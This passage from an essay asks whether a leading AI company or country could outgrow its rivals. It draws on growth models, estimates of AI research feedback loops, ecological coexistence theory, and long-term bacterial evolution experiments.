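Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. But in the discussion that followed, he said that to the extent progress is spread over many projects, the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion.

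One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". This unresolved question seems important to me because a short delay can be harmless or fatal depending on how much the leader can do in that time.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Countries have many more resources of their own to build on than companies do. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate economically without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

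When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks growth may speed up once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which makes more output. He notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. He illustrates the idea with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y* is a country's output and *Y*₀ is its starting value. This is the growth law with *p* = 2, so the biggest economy pulls away from the others.

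The leader's economy would have to grow a great deal before it dominated world output. If the leader starts with 60 percent of output and everyone else forms a single bloc with 40 percent, then under the equation the leader's share reaches 86 percent after its economy has grown tenfold, and passes 99 percent only after it has grown about 200-fold.

The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would together outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that the United States would pass half after an AI boom, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise would put the American share at about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

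No country makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries that would take time to replace. Davidson argues that the leader could withstand losing this trade. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what was left, and it could also separate gradually or threaten to separate to negotiate better terms.

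He is much less sure about copying. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. A rival can take apart the leader's robots, or train its own model on the outputs of a model the leader sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by helping, say, German factories build new machines, which would then be in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to China.

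Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a coalition of the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries. The winning bloc would then contain several countries, and some of them might later try to outgrow the others. He thinks a single company is less likely than a single country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

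A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects copying to become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human employees could leak secrets and no human spies could join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone if it had a large head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But rivals could still learn from the products, and most of the economic value comes from selling those.

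### Do the returns to AI research exceed the threshold?

Economists have tried to estimate a quantity very close to *p* for AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, matching GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 700 times less training time in 2026.

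Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They may make the next discovery harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones. They also produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. The combined effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery that results from a 1 percent improvement in efficiency:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of capability on discovery)

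With people and computing power held fixed, progress gradually fizzles out if the total is below 1, grows exponentially if it is exactly 1, and accelerates by itself if it is above 1. These are the same three growth laws, with the elasticity in place of *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.4 and a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent. If each 1 percent of capability speeds up discovery by 1 percent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and research accelerates. If it speeds up discovery by 0.5 percent, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and research slows down unless somebody adds people or chips. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where only the direct effect operates, the measured value is well below 1.

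For AI, Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, so the estimate is better evidence that the threshold is within reach than that AI research is safely below it.

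The main reason for doubt is that research needs inputs other than intelligence. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding 1.6 times faster, the project takes a little over eight weeks. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes five. The effect of capability on discovery would then fall towards zero as AI improved, and so would the total elasticity.

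Computing power for experiments could be such a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But nobody knows how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from changes in relative prices, their results were inconclusive.

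Data may matter as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of publicly known designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If this also holds for large models, an AI that only invents better designs would be working on the smaller of the two sources of progress.

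Bottlenecks can also produce temporary spurts. Suppose training involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. That step improves dramatically, but the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

A company with better AI also earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push growth over the threshold even if the research loop alone is too weak. The economic loop is slower because factories and power plants take time to build, but it may matter more for the gap between rivals, since a company keeps the revenue it earns while its algorithms can leak.

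An elasticity above 1 for the whole field would not by itself make one company dominant. If all companies read the same papers and hire from the same pool, they accelerate together. For a lead to widen proportionally, the feedback loop has to run mainly through things that each company keeps to itself.

### What the acceleration of 2026 shows

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own systems help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results vary a lot by task, and agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs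 but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

These numbers show that AI contributes more to research than it did at the start of the year, which strengthens one link in the loop. They don't measure how much faster discoveries arrive. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may become a tighter limit. In August, agents still did very little high-level planning.

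Estimates of the resulting speed-up are lower than the activity figures. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and later at 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in METR's *Notes* that individual Anthropic researchers probably get more than a twofold boost, because contributors there merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

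A boost of this kind raises *k* but is weak evidence about *p*, because a company whose researchers doubled their speed once and got no faster after that would still grow according to the same law as before. The boost would show that *p* is above 1 only if it kept increasing as the AI improved, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

Striking recent evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

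This might be the start of self-sustaining acceleration, or it might have one of several more ordinary explanations. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. The company could have applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, with plenty of unused computing power, which would produce a steep drop even if AI did nothing to speed up the research.

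The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Nobody can read *p* off the curve anyway, because its definition requires holding inputs such as the number of chips fixed, and that number was rising at the same time.

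Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The omission can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

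Broader capability measures also show acceleration, though of a different shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not speed up.

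*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, looks at the leading companies separately and finds that each sped up once, by a factor of about two, and then continued at a steady pace. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were already accelerating itself, we would expect the pace to keep rising. A single step looks more like the effect of a new technique, probably large-scale reinforcement learning, that raised *k* at one company and about a year later at the other. OpenAI took the lead after its step and Anthropic caught up after its own, so at least this acceleration did not remain exclusive to the company that had it first.

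## When a stronger competitor and a weaker one coexist

Under exponential growth, an invader with a constant advantage replaces the residents, but only if both compete for exactly the same resources. Many competitors use partly different ones. If one plant draws most of its water from deep soil and another from near the surface, the stronger competitor mainly dries out its own layer as it spreads, and the other keeps most of its supply. Ecologists can calculate how large an advantage a species needs to eliminate a competitor like this.

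### A model of two competitors

The standard model is named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it in the 1920s and 1930s. For two species it is

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − α₁₁*N*₁ − α₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − α₂₂*N*₂ − α₂₁*N*₁)

*N* is the number of individuals of a species, and *r* is its growth rate per head in an empty habitat. Each α is the fraction of that growth rate that one individual takes away. α₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself, and α₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1. If α₁₁ is 0.001, each individual of species 1 takes away a thousandth of the species' growth rate, so the species stops growing at 1,000 individuals.

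To find out whether species 1 can invade species 2:

1. Let species 2 live alone. It grows until 1 − α₂₂*N*₂ = 0, so it settles at *N*₂ = 1/α₂₂.
2. Add a few individuals of species 1, too few to affect anything. With *N*₁ close to zero, their growth rate per head is *r*₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂). This is species 1's invasion growth rate.
3. It is positive if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂, which means that species 2 limits itself more than it limits species 1.
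4. By the same steps, species 2's invasion growth rate is *r*₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁), which is positive if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁.

Two competing species both persist if each can grow in number when it is rare and the other is common. Ecologists call this the mutual invasibility criterion. Johnson and Hastings (2022) explain in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* that recovery from rarity matters because changes in the environment will sooner or later push any population far below its usual size. If only one species can grow when rare, it excludes the other. If neither can, the species that was there first stays.

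### How big an edge the weaker species can survive

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote these inequalities with two quantities that are easier to interpret. Niche overlap, ρ, compares how strongly the species limit each other with how strongly they limit themselves:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

The fitness ratio compares their average competitive strength:

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

If we divide ρ by the fitness ratio, most of the terms cancel and leave α₁₂/α₂₂. If we multiply the two, we get α₂₁/α₁₁. Both of these have to be below 1 for coexistence, so the condition becomes

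ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

*On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) gives the same result in this notation. If ρ is close to 0, the species hardly affect each other and even a very poor competitor survives. If ρ is exactly 1, the two limits are equal and any edge leads to exclusion, as in the simple growth equation.

Growing faster helps a species even though the growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ don't appear in the condition, because each α measures harm as a share of *r*. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) also gives a version of the model with harm in absolute terms. In that version, a species has a fitness ratio of 1.1 if it grows 10 percent faster than its competitor in an empty habitat and is otherwise identical.

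Suppose species 1 has this 10 percent edge and ρ is 0.95. The upper limit is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A ratio of 1.1 is above it, so species 1 excludes species 2. If ρ is 0.8, the upper limit is 1.25 and both species persist.

To see how they divide the habitat, set α₁₁ = α₂₂ = 1, so that either species alone would reach the same number, which we can call 1. With ρ = 0.8, the other two coefficients are α₁₂ = 0.8/1.1 = 0.727 and α₂₁ = 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Growth stops for both species when *N*₁ = 0.76 and *N*₂ = 0.33, so the stronger one has about 69 percent of all individuals. The same calculation for other values of ρ gives:

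| Niche overlap (ρ) | Largest edge the weaker species can survive | Stronger species' final share with a 10 percent edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 percent | 55 percent |
| 0.8 | 25 percent | 69 percent |
| 0.9 | 11 percent | 95 percent |
| 0.95 | 5 percent | 100 percent |

Coexistence can therefore be very unequal. At ρ = 0.9 the weaker species makes up about 5 percent of the total, and in a small habitat it might easily die out by chance.

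Exclusion can also be slow. At ρ = 0.95, a rare species 2 shrinks at only 4.5 percent of the rate at which it would grow in an empty habitat. If its population could double every year without competitors, it would take about 22 years to halve. An observer watching for five years might well conclude that the two species were coexisting.

### When the first arrival wins

So far ρ has been below 1. If each species harms the other more than itself, ρ is above 1, and neither can invade the other when the fitness ratio is between 1/ρ and ρ. This is a priority effect, which the growth laws with *p* above 1 also produced.

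If ρ is 1.2 and the edge is still 10 percent, a few individuals of species 1 landing in a habitat full of species 2 will decline at about 9 percent of *r*₁, even though species 1 is stronger. A few individuals of species 2 in a habitat full of species 1 would decline at 32 percent of *r*₂, but the weaker species doesn't need to invade if it arrived first. The stronger species can still win if it arrives in large numbers. With equal values of *r*, and α₁₁ = α₂₂ as before, it takes over from any starting share above about 22 percent.

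Grainger (2019) points out that tests of coexistence theory had concentrated on pairs in which the same species always wins, despite growing evidence that the winner is often whichever species arrived first. Fixed values of α don't capture every way that arriving first can decide the winner. Zou and Rudolf, in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, distinguish priority effects caused by being common from those caused by changes in traits over time. For example, a seedling that sprouts two weeks early may be tall enough to shade its neighbours when they appear, even if they outnumber it.

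Arriving first can help a weaker species hold off a stronger one, but rats on islands show that it isn't always enough. Russell, Sataruddin and Heard (2014) modelled two similar invasive species, one normally dominant, that reach the same place. The outcome depended on how much the earlier species gained from already being there and on how many individuals of the later species arrived. Under some conditions, an established but normally weaker species could repel the stronger one. On real islands, however, black and brown rats from Europe replaced the Pacific rats that had arrived first.

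One such invasion happened on Honuea, a small island on an atoll in French Polynesia. Russell (2015) reports that Pacific rats had lived there for at least a hundred years before black rats arrived. The black rats are now larger and more numerous than the Pacific rats, according to *Ratas invasoras en una isla coralina*, a summary from the Spanish research station EBD-CSIC. Chemical traces in the rats' tissues showed that both species feed at the same level of the food chain, and that Pacific rats feed at that level on a nearby island without black rats too. So the black rats did not push the Pacific rats onto a different kind of diet. The black rats dominate by interference, which means hindering a competitor directly instead of using up its food first.

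A century's head start didn't protect the Pacific rats. The black rat may have been so much stronger that its fitness ratio was above the model's ρ, in which case arrival order makes no difference. Or enough black rats may have come ashore to exceed the threshold.

An AI company could benefit from a priority effect if, say, software developers build their products around the model that most people already use. That might hold off a slightly better newcomer, but it would help less against a much better one, or against one that starts with a large share because it already owns a popular phone or search engine.

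### Different invaders and stronger invaders

*Plant invasions and the niche* (MacDougall, Gilbert and Levine, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of difference between species. A niche difference makes a species grow better when it is rare, as when it roots at a depth that the residents leave unused. A fitness difference helps a species however common it is. An imported plant that has left its insect enemies behind has this kind of advantage over the natives. The paper argues that people confuse the two kinds of difference when they expect, as they often do, that the strangest newcomers will do the most damage.

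A niche difference makes it easier for an invader to get in, but it also makes it easier for the residents to survive. A fitness advantage helps the invader to enter and increases the harm it does. With ρ = 0.8, and both species equally numerous when alone, an invader has four possible fates:

| Invader's fitness relative to the resident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | It fails to establish |
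| 0.8 to 1 | It enters but stays in the minority |
| 1 to 1.25 | It becomes the majority, and the resident survives |
| Above 1.25 | It replaces the resident |

An invader with a 10 percent edge cuts the resident to 33 percent of its former numbers at this overlap. If ρ falls to 0.5, the resident keeps 60 percent. If ρ stays at 0.8 and the invader's edge doubles to 20 percent, the resident keeps only 11 percent. (There is an exception for invaders that are weaker than the resident. They can't enter at all without some niche difference, so a bit more of it can increase the harm they do from nothing to something.)

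The most damaging invaders should therefore be species that need the same things as the residents and are better at getting them. MacDougall and colleagues support this by citing the poor correlation between how easily species establish and how much they affect natives. They also note that most introduced species that establish stay at low density, and infer that niche differences are usually large enough for coexistence. The inference is reasonable but a little circular, since they deduce these niche differences partly from the natives' survival and concede that the differences aren't always obvious.

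Plants that take nitrogen from the air combine both kinds of difference. They use a supply that their neighbours can't reach, which helps them get started on poor soil. Such plants often transform the places they invade, even though using a separate supply should by itself leave the neighbours mostly unharmed. MacDougall and colleagues explain that the extra nitrogen lets them grow tall and take the light, which all the plants need. So a newcomer can enter through a separate niche and then use what it gains there to compete for something shared.

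A company might do the same in AI by starting with a specialised product that the leading laboratories ignore, then spending the profits on chips that those laboratories also want. The leaders could coexist more easily with a company that only ever sells the specialised product. They should worry most about a rival that sells a better or cheaper version of nearly the same product as theirs.

### What ecologists have measured

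To find out which of the processes in the theory actually keep species together, ecologists grow species alone and in mixtures, or follow wild populations for years, and estimate the coefficients from the results. They can then calculate how fast each species would grow when rare, and how much slower it would grow if a particular process stopped.

Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* They screened 1,230 search results and found 84 studies that applied the theory to an actual community, in the field or in a laboratory. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, and 24 measured the contribution of specific mechanisms.

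One mechanism is the temporal storage effect, in which species do well at different times. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two bird species that compete for nest sites. One thrives in the wet season and the other in the dry season, so each has good conditions when its competitor is doing badly. Some part of the population, such as long-lived adults or dormant seeds, must also survive the bad periods to preserve the gains from the good ones. Fluctuations can wipe out an invader, but here they protect whichever species is rare.

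Adler and colleagues counted how often each mechanism raised a species' invasion growth rate. A mechanism with no overall effect should raise it about 50 percent of the time.

| Mechanism | Positive effect | 95 percent confidence interval | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal storage effect | 69 percent | 49 to 84 percent | 94 observations, 8 studies |
| Variation-independent mechanisms | 79 percent | 62 to 90 percent | 62 observations, 12 studies |
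| Relative nonlinearity of competition | 49 percent | 33 to 65 percent | 35 observations, 4 studies |

Variation-independent mechanisms are those that would still operate if conditions never changed, such as species using different resources or suffering from different diseases. Relative nonlinearity means that some species do better when the supply of a resource fluctuates, while their competitors do better when it is steady.

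Adler and colleagues regard the evidence for both the storage effect and variation-independent mechanisms as solid. It looks weaker for the storage effect, because that interval just includes 50 percent. The 69 and 79 percent figures are shares of observations, each usually of one species in one community, and don't measure how often species coexist. Species in a natural community have usually already persisted together, so we would expect to find something that keeps them together, but a random newcomer might do worse.

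The sample is narrow. Of the 84 studies, 41 cover grasslands and other communities of herbaceous plants, and 33 of those are about annuals, mainly in California, Spain and Australia. Annuals are easy to experiment on because they are small and die within a year. Only three studies measured the storage effect across space instead of time. None measured how much species benefit from being concentrated in the places that suit them best, which Adler and colleagues suspect may be the strongest mechanism in many communities.

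Of 64 studies that fitted a model, only six tested it on independent data. Nine compared the model with the data used to build it, and 49 did no validation at all. Validation matters because the calculations extrapolate to situations that nobody observed, such as a common species becoming extremely rare. Miscounting the competitors around a plant is also a known source of bias. It may lead researchers to overestimate how strongly a species limits itself and underestimate how strongly it limits others, which would make ρ look lower, and coexistence easier, than it is.

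Two species can differ in many ways without being protected from each other's competition. Several studies comparing many pairs of species found that distantly related species differ more in fitness than closely related ones do, while the link between relatedness and niche differences is weaker. Soil microbes can also create niche differences, for example when a plant builds up diseases that mostly harm its own species. But the same microbes often favour one competitor so strongly that it wins anyway.

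### Objections to separating niche from fitness

Song and colleagues studied models that describe what the species consume. They found that changing either overlap or strength, the two quantities in Chesson's condition, nearly always changes the other, in a direction that depends on the details.

In the worked example, suppose the stronger species begins to chase the weaker one away from food, as the black rats might, and α₂₁ rises from 0.88 to 1.1 with the other coefficients unchanged. Then ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and the fitness ratio from 1.1 to 1.23, so the weaker species is now excluded. The same change shrank its niche and made its competitor stronger, so it would be hard to say which of the two caused the exclusion.

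Barabás and colleagues object that niche differences and fitness differences only summarise the invasion growth rates and don't exist as separate, measurable properties. On this view, the claim that species coexist when niche differences outweigh fitness differences means only that every species can grow when rare. Asking which of two coexisting species is stronger can also be misleading. If each specialises in a different resource, the species that looks superior is the one whose resource we take as the baseline.

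Very similar species do not necessarily coexist easily, despite the popular idea that they should because neither has much of an advantage. Suppose two species differ slightly in a single trait, and competition between them weakens as that difference grows. The fitness gap is then proportional to the difference, while the protection from having separate niches is proportional to its square. Halving the difference halves the weaker species' disadvantage but cuts its protection to a quarter. Below some difference, the protection is too small to offset the disadvantage, and the weaker species dies out. Similarly, two AI models that are almost equally good and do almost the same things may be less likely to share a market in the long run than two that differ more.

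The approach has a more serious problem with three or more species. Barabás and colleagues describe three species spaced evenly along a trait, such as the size of seed they prefer. Each limits itself more than it limits either of the others, and none has an overall advantage, yet they may not all coexist. The middle species can keep out either neighbour when it has the habitat to itself, but it can't get in once both are established, because it then has competitors on both sides.

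With many species, it may be unclear which invasion growth rates to use. Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, point out that when ecologists remove one species to see whether it could return, some of the others may not survive without it, as when a predator loses its prey. They instead work out every combination of species that could persist, then map which invasions would turn one combination into another. The map shows whether the community settles into one final state, has several possible final states that depend on the order of arrival, or keeps cycling.

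Mutual invasibility can also give the wrong answer for two species. If both suffer from strong Allee effects, neither can grow from a few individuals, but they may coexist indefinitely if both start common. Johnson and Hastings also describe the opposite problem, called "the resident strikes back", in which an invader grows at first but the resident later drives it out.

Adler and colleagues, who include Song, see these limitations as "important qualifiers more than barriers" for current uses of the theory in ecology. They accept that there is no single correct way to divide up an invasion growth rate, and think the choice should depend on the question. For two competitors in the Lotka–Volterra model, none of the objections changes the basic result that both persist when each limits itself more than it limits the other. But the objections do affect predictions about the effect of changing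 ρ while holding everything else fixed. A rule for two competitors may also fail in a world with five AI powers.

### Do rival AI powers need the same things?

A limiting factor is anything that affects a population's growth and changes as populations grow, such as food, predators or places to hide. Without fluctuations, the number of species that can coexist at a stable equilibrium is at most the number of limiting factors. Two species therefore need at least two factors to coexist this way, though having two doesn't guarantee it. The factors may be hard to spot. For example, bacteria in a flask with a single sugar can coexist because some of them live on what others excrete.

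To apply this to AI, we need to ask which resources limit each actor's growth and which actors use them up. Two American laboratories that buy chips from the same manufacturer, hire from the same group of researchers and sell to the same customers probably overlap a great deal. When one buys a chip, neither can buy it again, so each limits its rival's growth about as much as its own. The way customers divide among AI models gives a first clue about this overlap, though rivals might share a market for a few years only because exclusion is slow.

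The United States and China overlap less. American data centres don't use up Chinese electricity, and each government can reserve its military and public contracts for domestic companies. Export controls are meant to widen America's lead, but they may also reduce the overlap and so make China harder to eliminate. If China can't buy American-designed chips, it is weaker while the shortage lasts, which raises the fitness ratio in America's favour. But it also has more reason to build its own supply, and American demand wouldn't drain that supply.

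It is harder to say whether general capability would erase niches that exist today. Niches in nature often rest on trade-offs, since a plant that puts more energy into deep roots has less for leaves. A company that makes legal software survives next to a large AI laboratory partly because the laboratory's model isn't as good at legal work. If a more general model became better at law, medicine, chip design and every other field, many separate markets would merge into one. Even if the leader's edge stayed at 10 percent, a rise in niche overlap (ρ) from 0.8 to 0.95 would take the follower from 31 percent of the total to nothing.

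This merging may be incomplete. While chips are scarce, a laboratory whose model is best at everything would still have to choose what to use it for, and it would probably leave the less profitable work to weaker competitors. They would lose some of that protection as chips became plentiful. Land, power stations and armed forces also belong to particular countries, and a better model doesn't by itself transfer them to anyone else. Anyone who predicts a single dominant AI power needs to explain how an advantage in software would overcome other countries' control of these resources.

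## Advantages that shrink with success and leaders that are overtaken

Chesson's condition takes the competitors' abilities as given, and the growth equation assumes a constant advantage. But an advantage may shrink as its holder spreads, and a trailing competitor may be improving faster than the leader. Biologists can look for both effects in bacteria, which go through thousands of generations in a few years.

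### Twelve populations and one sugar

The microbiologist Richard Lenski started the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988 and looks back on it in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). He set up twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each from a single cell. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The cells multiply about a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Each doubling counts as a generation, and the experiment has now passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

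The design was meant to keep competition simple. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) explains that the flasks contain no predators, parasites or other species. The liquid is well mixed, so there are no separate places to live. The bacteria don't exchange genes, and there is so little glucose that few waste products should build up for other cells to feed on. Each population has about 5 million cells even at its daily low, so chance matters little for any type that is already common. If a small advantage reliably leads to complete replacement anywhere, it should do so in these flasks.

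The researchers also freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. They can revive the frozen cells to test bacteria in competition with their ancestors, or to rerun part of a population's evolution and see whether it turns out the same way.

Complete replacement did happen, often quickly. Maddamsetti and colleagues tracked 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population. Of these, 25 spread to all or nearly all of the population, most within a few thousand generations, and 17 died out. Beneficial mutations in the experiment typically give an advantage of 1 to 10 percent. If the advantage stayed constant, a mutant with a 10 percent advantage would rise from 1 to 99 percent of the population in about 20 days, and one with a 1 percent advantage in under seven months.

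But many of these takeovers slowed near the end. One lineage was undetectable at generation 2,000 and made up the vast majority by generation 2,500, but it didn't eliminate its last competitors until after generation 5,000. With a constant advantage, it would have eliminated them much sooner.

### How often the advantage stays constant

Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, directly tested whether advantages stay constant. They used five mutations that often spread early in Lenski's experiment and that biologists had regarded as beneficial under all its conditions. They put these into the ancestral strain one at a time and in every possible pair, making 15 mutant strains. Each mutant competed against the ancestor, and each double mutant also competed against the two corresponding single mutants.

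Ascensao and colleagues ran each competition for two daily cycles from four starting points, with the mutant at about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent of the population. The competitors carried red or yellow fluorescent proteins so that a machine could count them cell by cell. The researchers measured the advantage as the rise in the mutant's log odds per day. If the advantage were constant, the log odds would rise equally fast from all four starting points.

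In a study by Ascensao and colleagues, the mutant's advantage changed as it became more common in about 80 percent of the pairs tested. The advantage shrank in about 75 percent of the competitions, a pattern biologists call negative frequency dependence, and grew in two. Mutants with the largest advantage when rare tended to lose the most of it as they spread. When the researchers simulated the measured effects, negative frequency dependence typically added hundreds of generations to the average time a mutant took to replace its competitor completely.

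Most of these mutants would still take over, though. In at least two pairs, the advantage became a disadvantage once the mutant was common enough, so the two strains could coexist. In most of the others, the advantage shrank but the mutant still had an edge on average. The 80 percent figure measures how often it is wrong to assume a constant *s*, not how often the weaker strain survives.

The experiment also showed that comparing strains with the same reference strain, as a benchmark does, can give a misleading picture of how they would fare against each other. For several combinations of strains A, B and C, the advantages of A and B over C gave a clearly wrong prediction of how A would do against B, typically too high or too low by around 20 percent.

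The 2025 paper attributes part of the shrinking advantage to glucose running out sooner when the faster strain is in the majority, which leaves that strain less time to pull ahead. This effect is fairly weak by itself. In the paper's model, the time until the glucose is gone is inversely proportional to the growth rate of the majority strain. A mutant that grows 10 percent faster therefore cuts that time to 1/1.1 of its former length once it is in the majority, and its daily gain drops by about 9 percent. Running out of glucose early can never turn an advantage into a disadvantage, so something else must be happening in the pairs that could coexist. A February 2026 version of the abstract, on the experiment's website, The LTEE, omits this explanation and describes opposing effects at different stages of the day, whose balance determines the overall result.

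### A fast lineage that feeds a slow one

In one of the twelve populations, two lineages have coexisted for most of the experiment, both present by generation 6,500. Researchers call them L and S because they form large and small colonies on a plate. L grows about 20 percent faster on fresh glucose, and by the log-odds rule that advantage should have eliminated S within weeks.

Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, traced S's survival to two costs of growing fast:

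- Fast growth produces waste. To grow quickly, a cell has to rely more on fermentation, which needs less protein for the energy it supplies but releases acetate. Acetate is still food for a cell that can use it.
- Fast growth makes it harder to change food. To live on acetate, a cell must run part of its sugar-processing chemistry in reverse, and fast-growing cells take longer to make the switch.

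L therefore gains ground while there is glucose. When the glucose runs out, both lineages stop growing, but S recovers first and eats the acetate that L has left behind. The more L there is, the more acetate there is for S. If S becomes common, acetate gets scarce and L's speed on glucose matters more. *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria* reported chemical tests of this idea, which found acetate in the liquid where L had grown and none left after S had grown in the same liquid.

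Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the lineages at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. After several days of transfers, all the mixtures had settled into stable coexistence. When they then added a lot of acetate every day, S no longer depended on L for its supply, and L died out. When they replaced the glucose with glycerol, on which the cells release no acetate, L died out again because, despite its superiority on glucose, it grew more slowly than S on glycerol.

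The balance between L and S has also shifted. Le Gac and colleagues (2012) found in *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages* that the two had coexisted for more than 30,000 generations while both kept evolving, and that L had encroached on S's niche. They revived cells from different dates and tested which could invade which. L could invade S from earlier or later generations, but S could invade only earlier versions of L. S seems to have survived because it kept improving, and it might well have disappeared if it had stopped evolving.

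*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine of the experiment's twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. The experiment's design was supposed to exclude separate niches, but evolution created them in about two teaspoons of sugar water.

Even a major new ability didn't produce a single winner. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which was present in the liquid but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The citrate eaters released several other substances as they grew, and cells without the new ability evolved to live on those. A 2023 study listed on The LTEE describes how a flask with one limiting resource became one with at least five. A 2024 study on the same site separated pairs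 of coexisting lineages and grew one lineage without its partner. The isolated lineage consistently split into two again.

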